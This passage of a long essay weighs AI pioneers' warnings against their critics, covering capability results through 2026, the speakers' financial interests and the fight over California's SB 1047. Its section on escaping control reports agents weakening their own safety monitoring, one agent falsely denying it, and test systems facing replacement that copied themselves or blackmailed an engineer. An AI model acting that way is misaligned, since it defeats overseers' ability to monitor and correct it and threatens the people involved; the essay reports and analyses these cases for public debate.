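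Suppose a test asks for sums with five-digit answers and gives credit only if all five digits are right. If the model has the same chance of getting each digit right, independent of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that chance raised to the fifth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
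| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model whose accuracy on single digits rises steadily from 50% to 99% seems to go from hopeless to excellent at arithmetic. A plot with only a few model sizes could make this steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

That does correct claims that models acquire abilities out of nowhere, but it is little comfort to anyone worried about the trend. If a skill improves smoothly, researchers can extrapolate it more safely, and Bengio's case in 2024 relied on trends in AI's scores over two decades. Users also want the whole sum to be right, so smooth improvement can still abruptly change what a model is useful for.

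### What AI could do by late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many results in computer science depended. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with many yes-or-no variables and a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It held that the time needed to tell whether all the conditions can be met must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

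Three months earlier, a Claude model working with one researcher had found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. The model took 60 hours to find the attack, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026).

Results like these answer several of the 2023 objections. Nobody had refuted the hypothesis before, so the refutation can't have been in the training data. The reader's imagination can't be responsible either, because Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. And finding a new attack on a signature scheme is the kind of unfamiliar problem on which the octopus was supposed to fail. Bender and Koller could still say that the models don't know what their symbols mean. But it was a mistake to infer from their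 argument that language models would never do much that was difficult or new.

AI models still perform unevenly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the company's best public model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional. That is far above the 2.5% the best agent scored in October 2025, but the model still falls short on more than half the projects. Hinton's 2023 claim that AI was very close to surpassing people still looks premature, though much less so than it did then.

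### Is there now evidence that AI could escape control?

A machine that proves theorems may have no tendency to resist its operators, but Bengio's 2024 essay gives a more specific reason to expect trouble. Bengio imagines giving an AI a goal and a written rule about what it must not do. This works if the goal is easy to reach within the rule, but if it is hard, the system will tend to find ways to follow the rule's wording while defeating its purpose, like lawyers whose client wants more profit than the law intends to allow. Better problem-solvers should find more loopholes. Engineers can't rule this out by inspecting the system, because they design how it learns, not what it does.

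Some of what OpenAI disclosed in 2026 looks a lot like this. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

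These incidents are good evidence for part of what Hinton and Bengio feared, because they show that agents sometimes get round the controls people set, outside staged experiments and without anybody asking them to. They are not evidence of a plan to take power. Disabling a monitor that is in the way of a task doesn't show that an agent wants to survive. OpenAI also found out about both cases.

Bengio puts more weight on experiments. Pomeroy and Whiting report his account of tests in which AI systems learned that a newer system would replace them. Some tried to copy themselves to other computers, and some tried to blackmail the engineer in charge. Bengio's explanations are that the systems learned from human text to imitate people, who want to survive, and that a system needs to keep running to finish almost any task.

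A sceptic could reply that the researchers built these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and that the systems were reproducing plots from science fiction. The imitation explanation is close to Bender's picture of a system that recombines patterns in what people have written. But if a system with access to email and computers acts out a blackmail plot, the engineer receives a real threat. Bender's "stochastic parrot" would then help explain how the danger arises, without giving a reason to dismiss it.

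In October 2026, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's judgment that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

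This partly supports both sides. If models with the abilities of mid-2026 still posed a low risk of catastrophe, those of 2023 can hardly have been close to taking over, and critics were right to say so. But if the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it will grow as models improve, which is roughly what Bengio had been arguing. In his 2024 essay he wrote that nobody knew how to make an AI smarter than people behave as its developers intended, and nothing in METR's review suggests that anyone had since found a way.

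Bengio also cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He said that such figures deserve some trust, as economists' long-term forecasts do, though not enough to settle policy alone. They may deserve less trust than that, because the researchers had seen the same chatbots and heard the same arguments as Bengio. Their answers mostly show that his concern was not unusual among researchers.

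Like Price, he thought that with stakes this high, the burden of proof falls on people who see no danger. This principle about how to act under uncertainty can justify precautions, but it can't make a plausible story well supported. In 2023 the claim that AI might escape control was a plausible story with expert backing. By December 2026 observations supported some of its steps, but not yet the last one.

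### What Bender and Hanna still hold

Bender and Hanna maintained their position in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*, and Bender restated much of it in the encyclopedia article she finished in January 2026. Bender compares AI to a parlour trick. She argues that fluent text creates the illusion of a thinking being, which companies then use to sell systems for medicine, law or anything else people write about. She also argues that calling many different technologies "AI" makes them all seem as impressive as chatbots, including programs that supposedly identify criminals from photographs of their faces.

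Bender doubts reports of new abilities because of how researchers test for them. They usually measure a model on a fixed set of questions and then credit it with a general ability, such as reasoning. She thinks this is unjustified without a theory of how the system gets its answers right. She suggests instead that the system repeatedly chooses likely next words and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She recommends testing systems severely before anybody uses them.

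This demand is too strong for a mathematical proof. People can check a theorem without a theory of how the mathematician's brain works, and the same is true of a machine's proof. The demand is more reasonable for tasks whose results are harder to check. A model's success with Lean doesn't show that it will give a patient sound advice or decide a benefit claim fairly. Bender cites research that found AI systems failing because the task was impossible, the engineering was poor or the sellers had exaggerated.

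Bender also objects that the technologies people call AI are separate systems, each built for a particular purpose, and that the name wrongly suggests one flexible machine. That is true of a chess engine and a program that predicts protein shapes, but it describes language models less well, since people now use the same model to translate, write software and work on mathematics.

The book's other theme is hidden labour, which Bender and Hanna sum up as "AI is always people". By one estimate that Bender cites, work on data accounts for about 80% of the effort of building a machine-learning product, and workers in other countries turned out to be operating some supposedly automatic services. No hidden worker could have supplied an answer that no human knew, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes an internal model finding the central idea of its own refutation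 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis without human input. But the model learned from what mathematicians had written, and people rated and corrected its predecessors. Bender and Hanna's complaint about how companies treat and pay those people does not depend on how capable the machines are.

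## Should the pioneers' money, status and timing affect whether we believe them?

The pioneers' money, status and timing should affect how far we trust the parts of their warnings that we can't check. Hinton's wealth has no bearing on whether copies of a digital network can pool what they learn, because engineers can test that. It could matter for his guess that AI smarter than people is 5 to 20 years away, which rests mostly on his judgement.

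Critics have given four reasons for discounting the speakers:

- Hinton is rich and invests in AI companies.
- He spoke out only when he left Google at 75, when it could no longer hurt his career.
- The press listened to the "godfather of AI" after paying less attention to women who had spoken earlier.
- Talk of doom makes AI sound powerful, which suits the companies that sell it.

Bengio's case is a useful check on the complaints about money and timing, because he had no job at a tech giant to leave and reached nearly the same view as Hinton in the same few months.

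### When a speaker's interests matter

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a factory is leaking poison into a river, and then somebody tells you that it is. How much you should change your mind depends on how likely that person would be to say so if there were a leak, and how likely if there weren't.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if there is a leak | Chance of warning if there isn't | Your new estimate of a leak |
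|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour with no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| A firm that sells water filters | 80% | 70% | 11% |
| The factory's own chemist | 40% | 4% | 53% |

For the neighbour, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.8 divided by (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The filter firm would probably warn you whether or not there was a leak, so its warning is almost no evidence of one. But the warning doesn't make a leak less likely, as people wrongly assume when they treat a speaker's interest as a refutation. The chemist has good reasons to keep quiet, so her warning deserves more weight. If you can test the water yourself, it doesn't matter who gave the warning.

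Hinton and Bengio were warning against their own life's work, so they look more like people speaking against their own interests than people selling a solution. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton regretted his work and said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Admitting this hurts a scientist's pride a little. But a man who says he helped to invent something that could end humanity is also saying that his work was extremely important. Whittaker told Fast Company that Hinton was getting "the glow of your penitence" without having shown any solidarity when it counted.

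So the warning deserves some weight, but less than one from a chemist who could lose her job. Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker all took that risk, and all say Google pushed them out. Anyone who weighs testimony by what the speaker risks should have given theirs more weight than Hinton's. But much of what they said, such as the error rates in *Gender Shades*, didn't need to be taken on trust.

Outsiders did have to take some of Hinton's evidence on trust in 2023. He said in a 2025 podcast interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, that Google had systems very like ChatGPT a year before ChatGPT came out, and that seeing them had a big effect on him. Outsiders couldn't see those systems then. They need his word less now, because anyone can use far better systems and OpenAI itself has disclosed cases of its agents getting around controls.

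### Hinton's investments

Whittaker accused Hinton of having a financial interest in AI, imagining his real message as "I have millions of dollars, I am invested in many, many AI startups". The record broadly supports her. O'Brien reported that Hinton had invested in Cohere. Information Age's *Radical Ventures $550m fund for AI start-ups backed by market pioneers* listed Hinton, then still at Google, among the backers of a Toronto firm that was raising the money to invest in AI start-ups and already owned part of Cohere. Neither report gave the size of his stake.

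Hinton has kept ties to the AI industry since leaving Google. Hogg (2024), in *The 'Godfather of AI' quit Google a year ago*, reported that he had agreed to advise CuspAI, a start-up that uses AI to design materials for capturing carbon. Hinton said that of the challenges humanity will face, "some will be caused by AI while others can be solved by AI."

Hinton has been frank about going to Google for money. He told Bartlett that he has a son with learning difficulties and needed several million dollars to be sure the son would "never be out on the street". Academia didn't pay that much, and an online course he taught made nothing, so he and his two students auctioned their company. When Bartlett asked what he would tell his children to do about losing their jobs to AI, Hinton said that he had worked for Google for ten years and they had enough money, but that they were "not typical". Whittaker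 had made much the same point about him, that AI's present harms don't touch his own life.

But on the face of it, Hinton's investments gave him a reason to keep quiet. Someone who owns part of several AI start-ups does well if customers and investors are keen on AI, and badly if governments get frightened and restrict it. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, one of the companies Hinton invested in, complained that the warnings relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning" and harmed practical efforts to make policy. If the warnings were good for business, he would be an unlikely person to object.

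We can better judge whether money shapes a warning by looking at what the speaker asks for. Hinton's requests in May 2023 were fairly comfortable for an investor, and a suspicious reader could think he was protecting his shares. He told PBS News Hour that it would be "a big mistake" to stop developing AI, and wanted roughly equal resources to go into making it more powerful and keeping it under control. It is harder to explain his later positions that way. In 2024 he backed a California law that AI investors fought, and in 2025 he called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is harder still to explain as protecting his shares.

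Whittaker also argued that Hinton feared superintelligence because "men like me would not be the most powerful entities in the world". Chowdhury similarly argued that privilege shapes which risks people rank highest. If they are right, powerful men would tend to raise this alarm whether or not it was justified, so their warnings would be weaker evidence of danger. But Gomez, LeCun and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, were also well-placed men in the industry, and all three thought the fears overblown. Privilege therefore doesn't predict very well who fears an AI takeover, though it may explain why somebody overlooks a wrongful arrest.

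Bengio's interests changed after his warning. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that his non-profit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with $30 million to build AI that doesn't act on its own. LawZero will find money more easily if people fear autonomous AI, so readers should allow for this interest when he warns about agents now. But its need for money can't explain why he changed his mind two years earlier. Both men had a milder interest from the start. VentureBeat reported that in October 2023 they and their co-authors proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would benefit safety researchers.

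### Why Hinton left when he did

Hinton told Bartlett that he resigned mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire. He was making more mistakes when he programmed, which he found "very annoying". He chose the exact date so that he could talk freely about AI safety at a conference organised by MIT Technology Review. News stories tended to present his resignation as an act of conscience, and a year later Hogg still wrote that he had quit "dramatically".

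Hinton gave both reasons when he left Google. TechPowerUp reported that he had told the BBC it was time to retire, and The Logic's *Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns AI becoming increasingly dangerous* quoted his tweet that he had left so that he "could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". The two reasons are compatible, but his resignation is a poor measure of how frightened he was, because he would probably have left soon anyway.

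Google hadn't stopped Hinton from speaking out either. He says the company encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and told him he could do whatever he liked. He held back because of a habit that he thinks affects everyone who works for a big company. "You kind of censor yourself," he told Bartlett, adding that it feels wrong to say things that would damage the company "even if you could get away with it".

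I would guess most people who have had an employer recognise this, and it has an awkward consequence for the industry.

If a vice-president held back even though Google had promised he could speak freely, reassurances from people who work for AI companies should be trusted somewhat less too. Hinton applied this reasoning to his own praise of Google. According to TechPowerUp, he told the BBC that he had some good things to say about the company, and that they would be more credible if he didn't work there. He is only partly right, since people can stay loyal to a company after they leave.

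Whittaker thinks workers have more power when they stay in their jobs and refuse together to do the work. That is a good criticism of Hinton's conduct, and leaving before he spoke out took less courage. But leaving also made him more credible, because it gave him fewer reasons to shade the truth. He told Bartlett that he had an advantage over people still in the industry because he was old and unemployed and could say what he liked.

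Hinton seems to have spoken out within months of changing his mind about the danger. In his 2018 interview with Martin Ford he gave it low priority, and he later described "a eureka month or two" around the release of ChatGPT. The timing would damage his credibility if he had believed in the danger for years and hidden it until his money was safe, but the record doesn't suggest this.

### Does fear of AI sell AI?

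Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!", which he called a form of bluffing.

An article in The Wire Science explains how warning about extinction could bring in customers, money and lighter rules. If AI is powerful enough to end humanity, it must be important. Businesses and schools that don't adopt it will then worry about being left behind, and politicians will worry that investing too little or regulating too much will mean losing to China.

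In October 2023, Ng made a different accusation, that big technology companies were "lying" about some of the risks to bring on strict regulation and shut out competitors. LeCun didn't go that far. He thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and convinced that only they could be trusted with AI. He also said that Meta wasn't lying, but he worked there and so had an interest in defending it.

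These theories depend on company leaders saying alarming things, and some did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, all signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing. Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American, linked this to the "toothless voluntary commitments" that AI companies made at the White House that summer. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the statement, said many people in AI had long held such fears in private. If so, the fear came before the marketing, but he is the article's only source for those conversations.

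Rushkoff conceded that most of the signatories "mean well", and neither Hinton nor Bengio was selling a chatbot. But Baker's charge can still be partly right about the statement's effect, because the two scientists' names headed the list and lent respectability to executives further down who had products to sell.

Hanna and Bender suggested that company interests could also influence the warnings through research. Companies produce much of the research on what AI can do, they wrote, and people who fear doom then cite it. Their example was a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Even a completely honest speaker who relied on such a paper would be repeating the company's sales pitch. This is probably the most useful form of the criticism, since it applies to anybody. It is weaker against Hinton and Bengio, who mostly cited their own experience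 using the systems and an argument about hardware.

### Who supported SB 1047?

If talk of extinction were a scheme to get rules that suited the big companies, those companies should have welcomed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill would have applied only to the most powerful models, those costing over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause mass casualties or help with major cyberattacks or weapons, and to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill also protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster, so that researchers would depend less on a few large firms.

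On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum". They pointed out that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. AI investors had said the bill was based on science fiction, and the professors replied that, if so, companies should have no objection to being accountable for those risks. This reply is incomplete, because a company would have to pay for tests and lawyers even if the danger were imaginary.

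The companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement mostly went the other way:

| | Extinction statement, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | Signed | Supported it |
| OpenAI | Altman signed | Opposed it and wanted federal rules |
| Google | Head of Google DeepMind signed | Opposed it |
| Microsoft | Chief technology officer signed | Opposed it |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed | Asked for changes, then gave it cautious approval |
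| Meta | LeCun dismissed such fears | Opposed it |

Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta said it would deter innovation. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing the most advanced models safely, but argued that the federal government should handle weapons and national security. It suggested that states could instead pass laws on issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. OpenAI was therefore directing lawmakers from catastrophic risks towards present harms, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis would lead us to expect.

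Anthropic (2024) was the exception among the large developers, although it also worked to weaken the bill. It objected to a new state agency that would issue detailed guidance and to enforcement before any harm had happened. After legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the enforcement, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company wasn't certain. He also asked the state to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not to use the law for unrelated goals. Critics who suspect that AI companies would rather discuss catastrophe than their everyday business can fairly quote that line.

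Investors also opposed the bill. The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, the American venture capital association, predicted burdens on developers "without proportional safety benefits". Hinton had made venture investments himself, so supporting the bill went against his financial interest. The sacrifice may have been small, because most start-ups spend far less than $100 million on training a model and would have been exempt.

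Some people with more to lose also broke with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former staff of AI companies had issued a statement supporting the bill. The current employees among them correspond to the chemists in the factory example.

The bill's opponents also show why it is a bad idea to reject a claim because it suits somebody. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight trade associations and policy groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited academic research concluding that language models pose "no existential threat to humanity". Bender had been saying much the same. We shouldn't discount her argument because industry groups found a similar one convenient, or Hinton's because it suits somebody.

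Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The companies' resistance continued after the veto, with OpenAI (2025) asking California to avoid holding back innovation and comparing AI to the Space Race.

SB 1047 is strong evidence against Ng's theory, at least for state law, because most of the big companies fought the strict rules they supposedly wanted. It is weaker evidence against the advertising theory, because a company can boast about how dangerous its product might become and still fight any law that makes it act on the boast. Hanna and Bender accused the companies of doing roughly this. But Hinton and Bengio asked for the law. Their letter warned against relying on voluntary commitments when companies have "massive incentives" to neglect precautions,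 so they agreed with their critics on this point.

Hinton has since gone further. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in June, he said that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", while someone interested in humanity's future might place many bets on developing better kinds of AI. Bender still makes her own version of the complaint, saying in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

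### Who gets heard

Whittaker thought the coverage of Hinton showed whose concerns people take seriously: "Well, finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true." The women who signed the Free Press letter of May 2023 complained that the media had let chief executives and their publicists define the risks of technology. They noted that policymakers and company heads had asked to meet Hinton in response to his warnings, and said that former executives were becoming "fly-by-night activists even after profiting" from what they had built.

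The letter contains no figures. The 2018 British study of industry's place in AI coverage supports the complaint about executives, but it does not cover gender or race, and it predates Hinton's departure. A proper test would compare how often reporters quoted Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker in 2020 and 2021 with how often they quoted Hinton and Bengio in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT would complicate the comparison, because reporters were writing far more about AI by 2023 and would have quoted everybody more.

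There is better evidence that the title "godfather" impresses politicians. According to The Markup, Newsom told an audience in 2024 that it was important to respond to inventors like Hinton who insisted on regulation. Wiener's office promoted the bill as having the support of the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Neither argument is about what the bill would do. Hinton's fame got politicians to listen to him, but Newsom still vetoed the bill.

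Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, who had worked under Bengio, objected to this use of fame in a 2023 interview with VentureBeat. He respected both men but disliked the "hero scientist" narrative. He said thousands of people had built machine learning over decades. He thought the organisers of these letters had a reason for always putting Hinton and Bengio at the top. He had never signed such a petition, and said of his own predictions that "my authority is not well-calibrated".

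Cho's criticism is stronger than the one about wealth because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Inventing a method doesn't make someone good at forecasting what society will do with it, and Hinton and Bengio had just abandoned their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. LeCun shared the Turing Award with them and disagrees, so the prize can't settle who is right. Hinton's and Bengio's expertise counts for questions nearer to their work, such as how networks learn and how quickly they are improving.

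Cho was also wary of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing existential risk. VentureBeat noted that the Center for AI Safety got over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donors are prominent in the movement. That money influences which statements get written and publicised, but it doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio signed this one.

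The women who signed the May 2023 letter make their strongest point when they ask officials to consult more widely, because officials who hear only from Hinton will learn little about how border software treats refugees. But support for rules against catastrophe wasn't confined to wealthy white men. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, co-sponsored SB 1047, and Wiener's office listed women's groups among the supporters. Some of these groups may have cared more about whistleblowers or public computing than about catastrophe.

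Legislators had sometimes listened to the women who spoke earlier. Before Hinton and Bengio endorsed protection for AI whistleblowers, Ifeoma Ozoma, a former technology worker, co-sponsored California's Silenced No More Act. The law lets employees talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.
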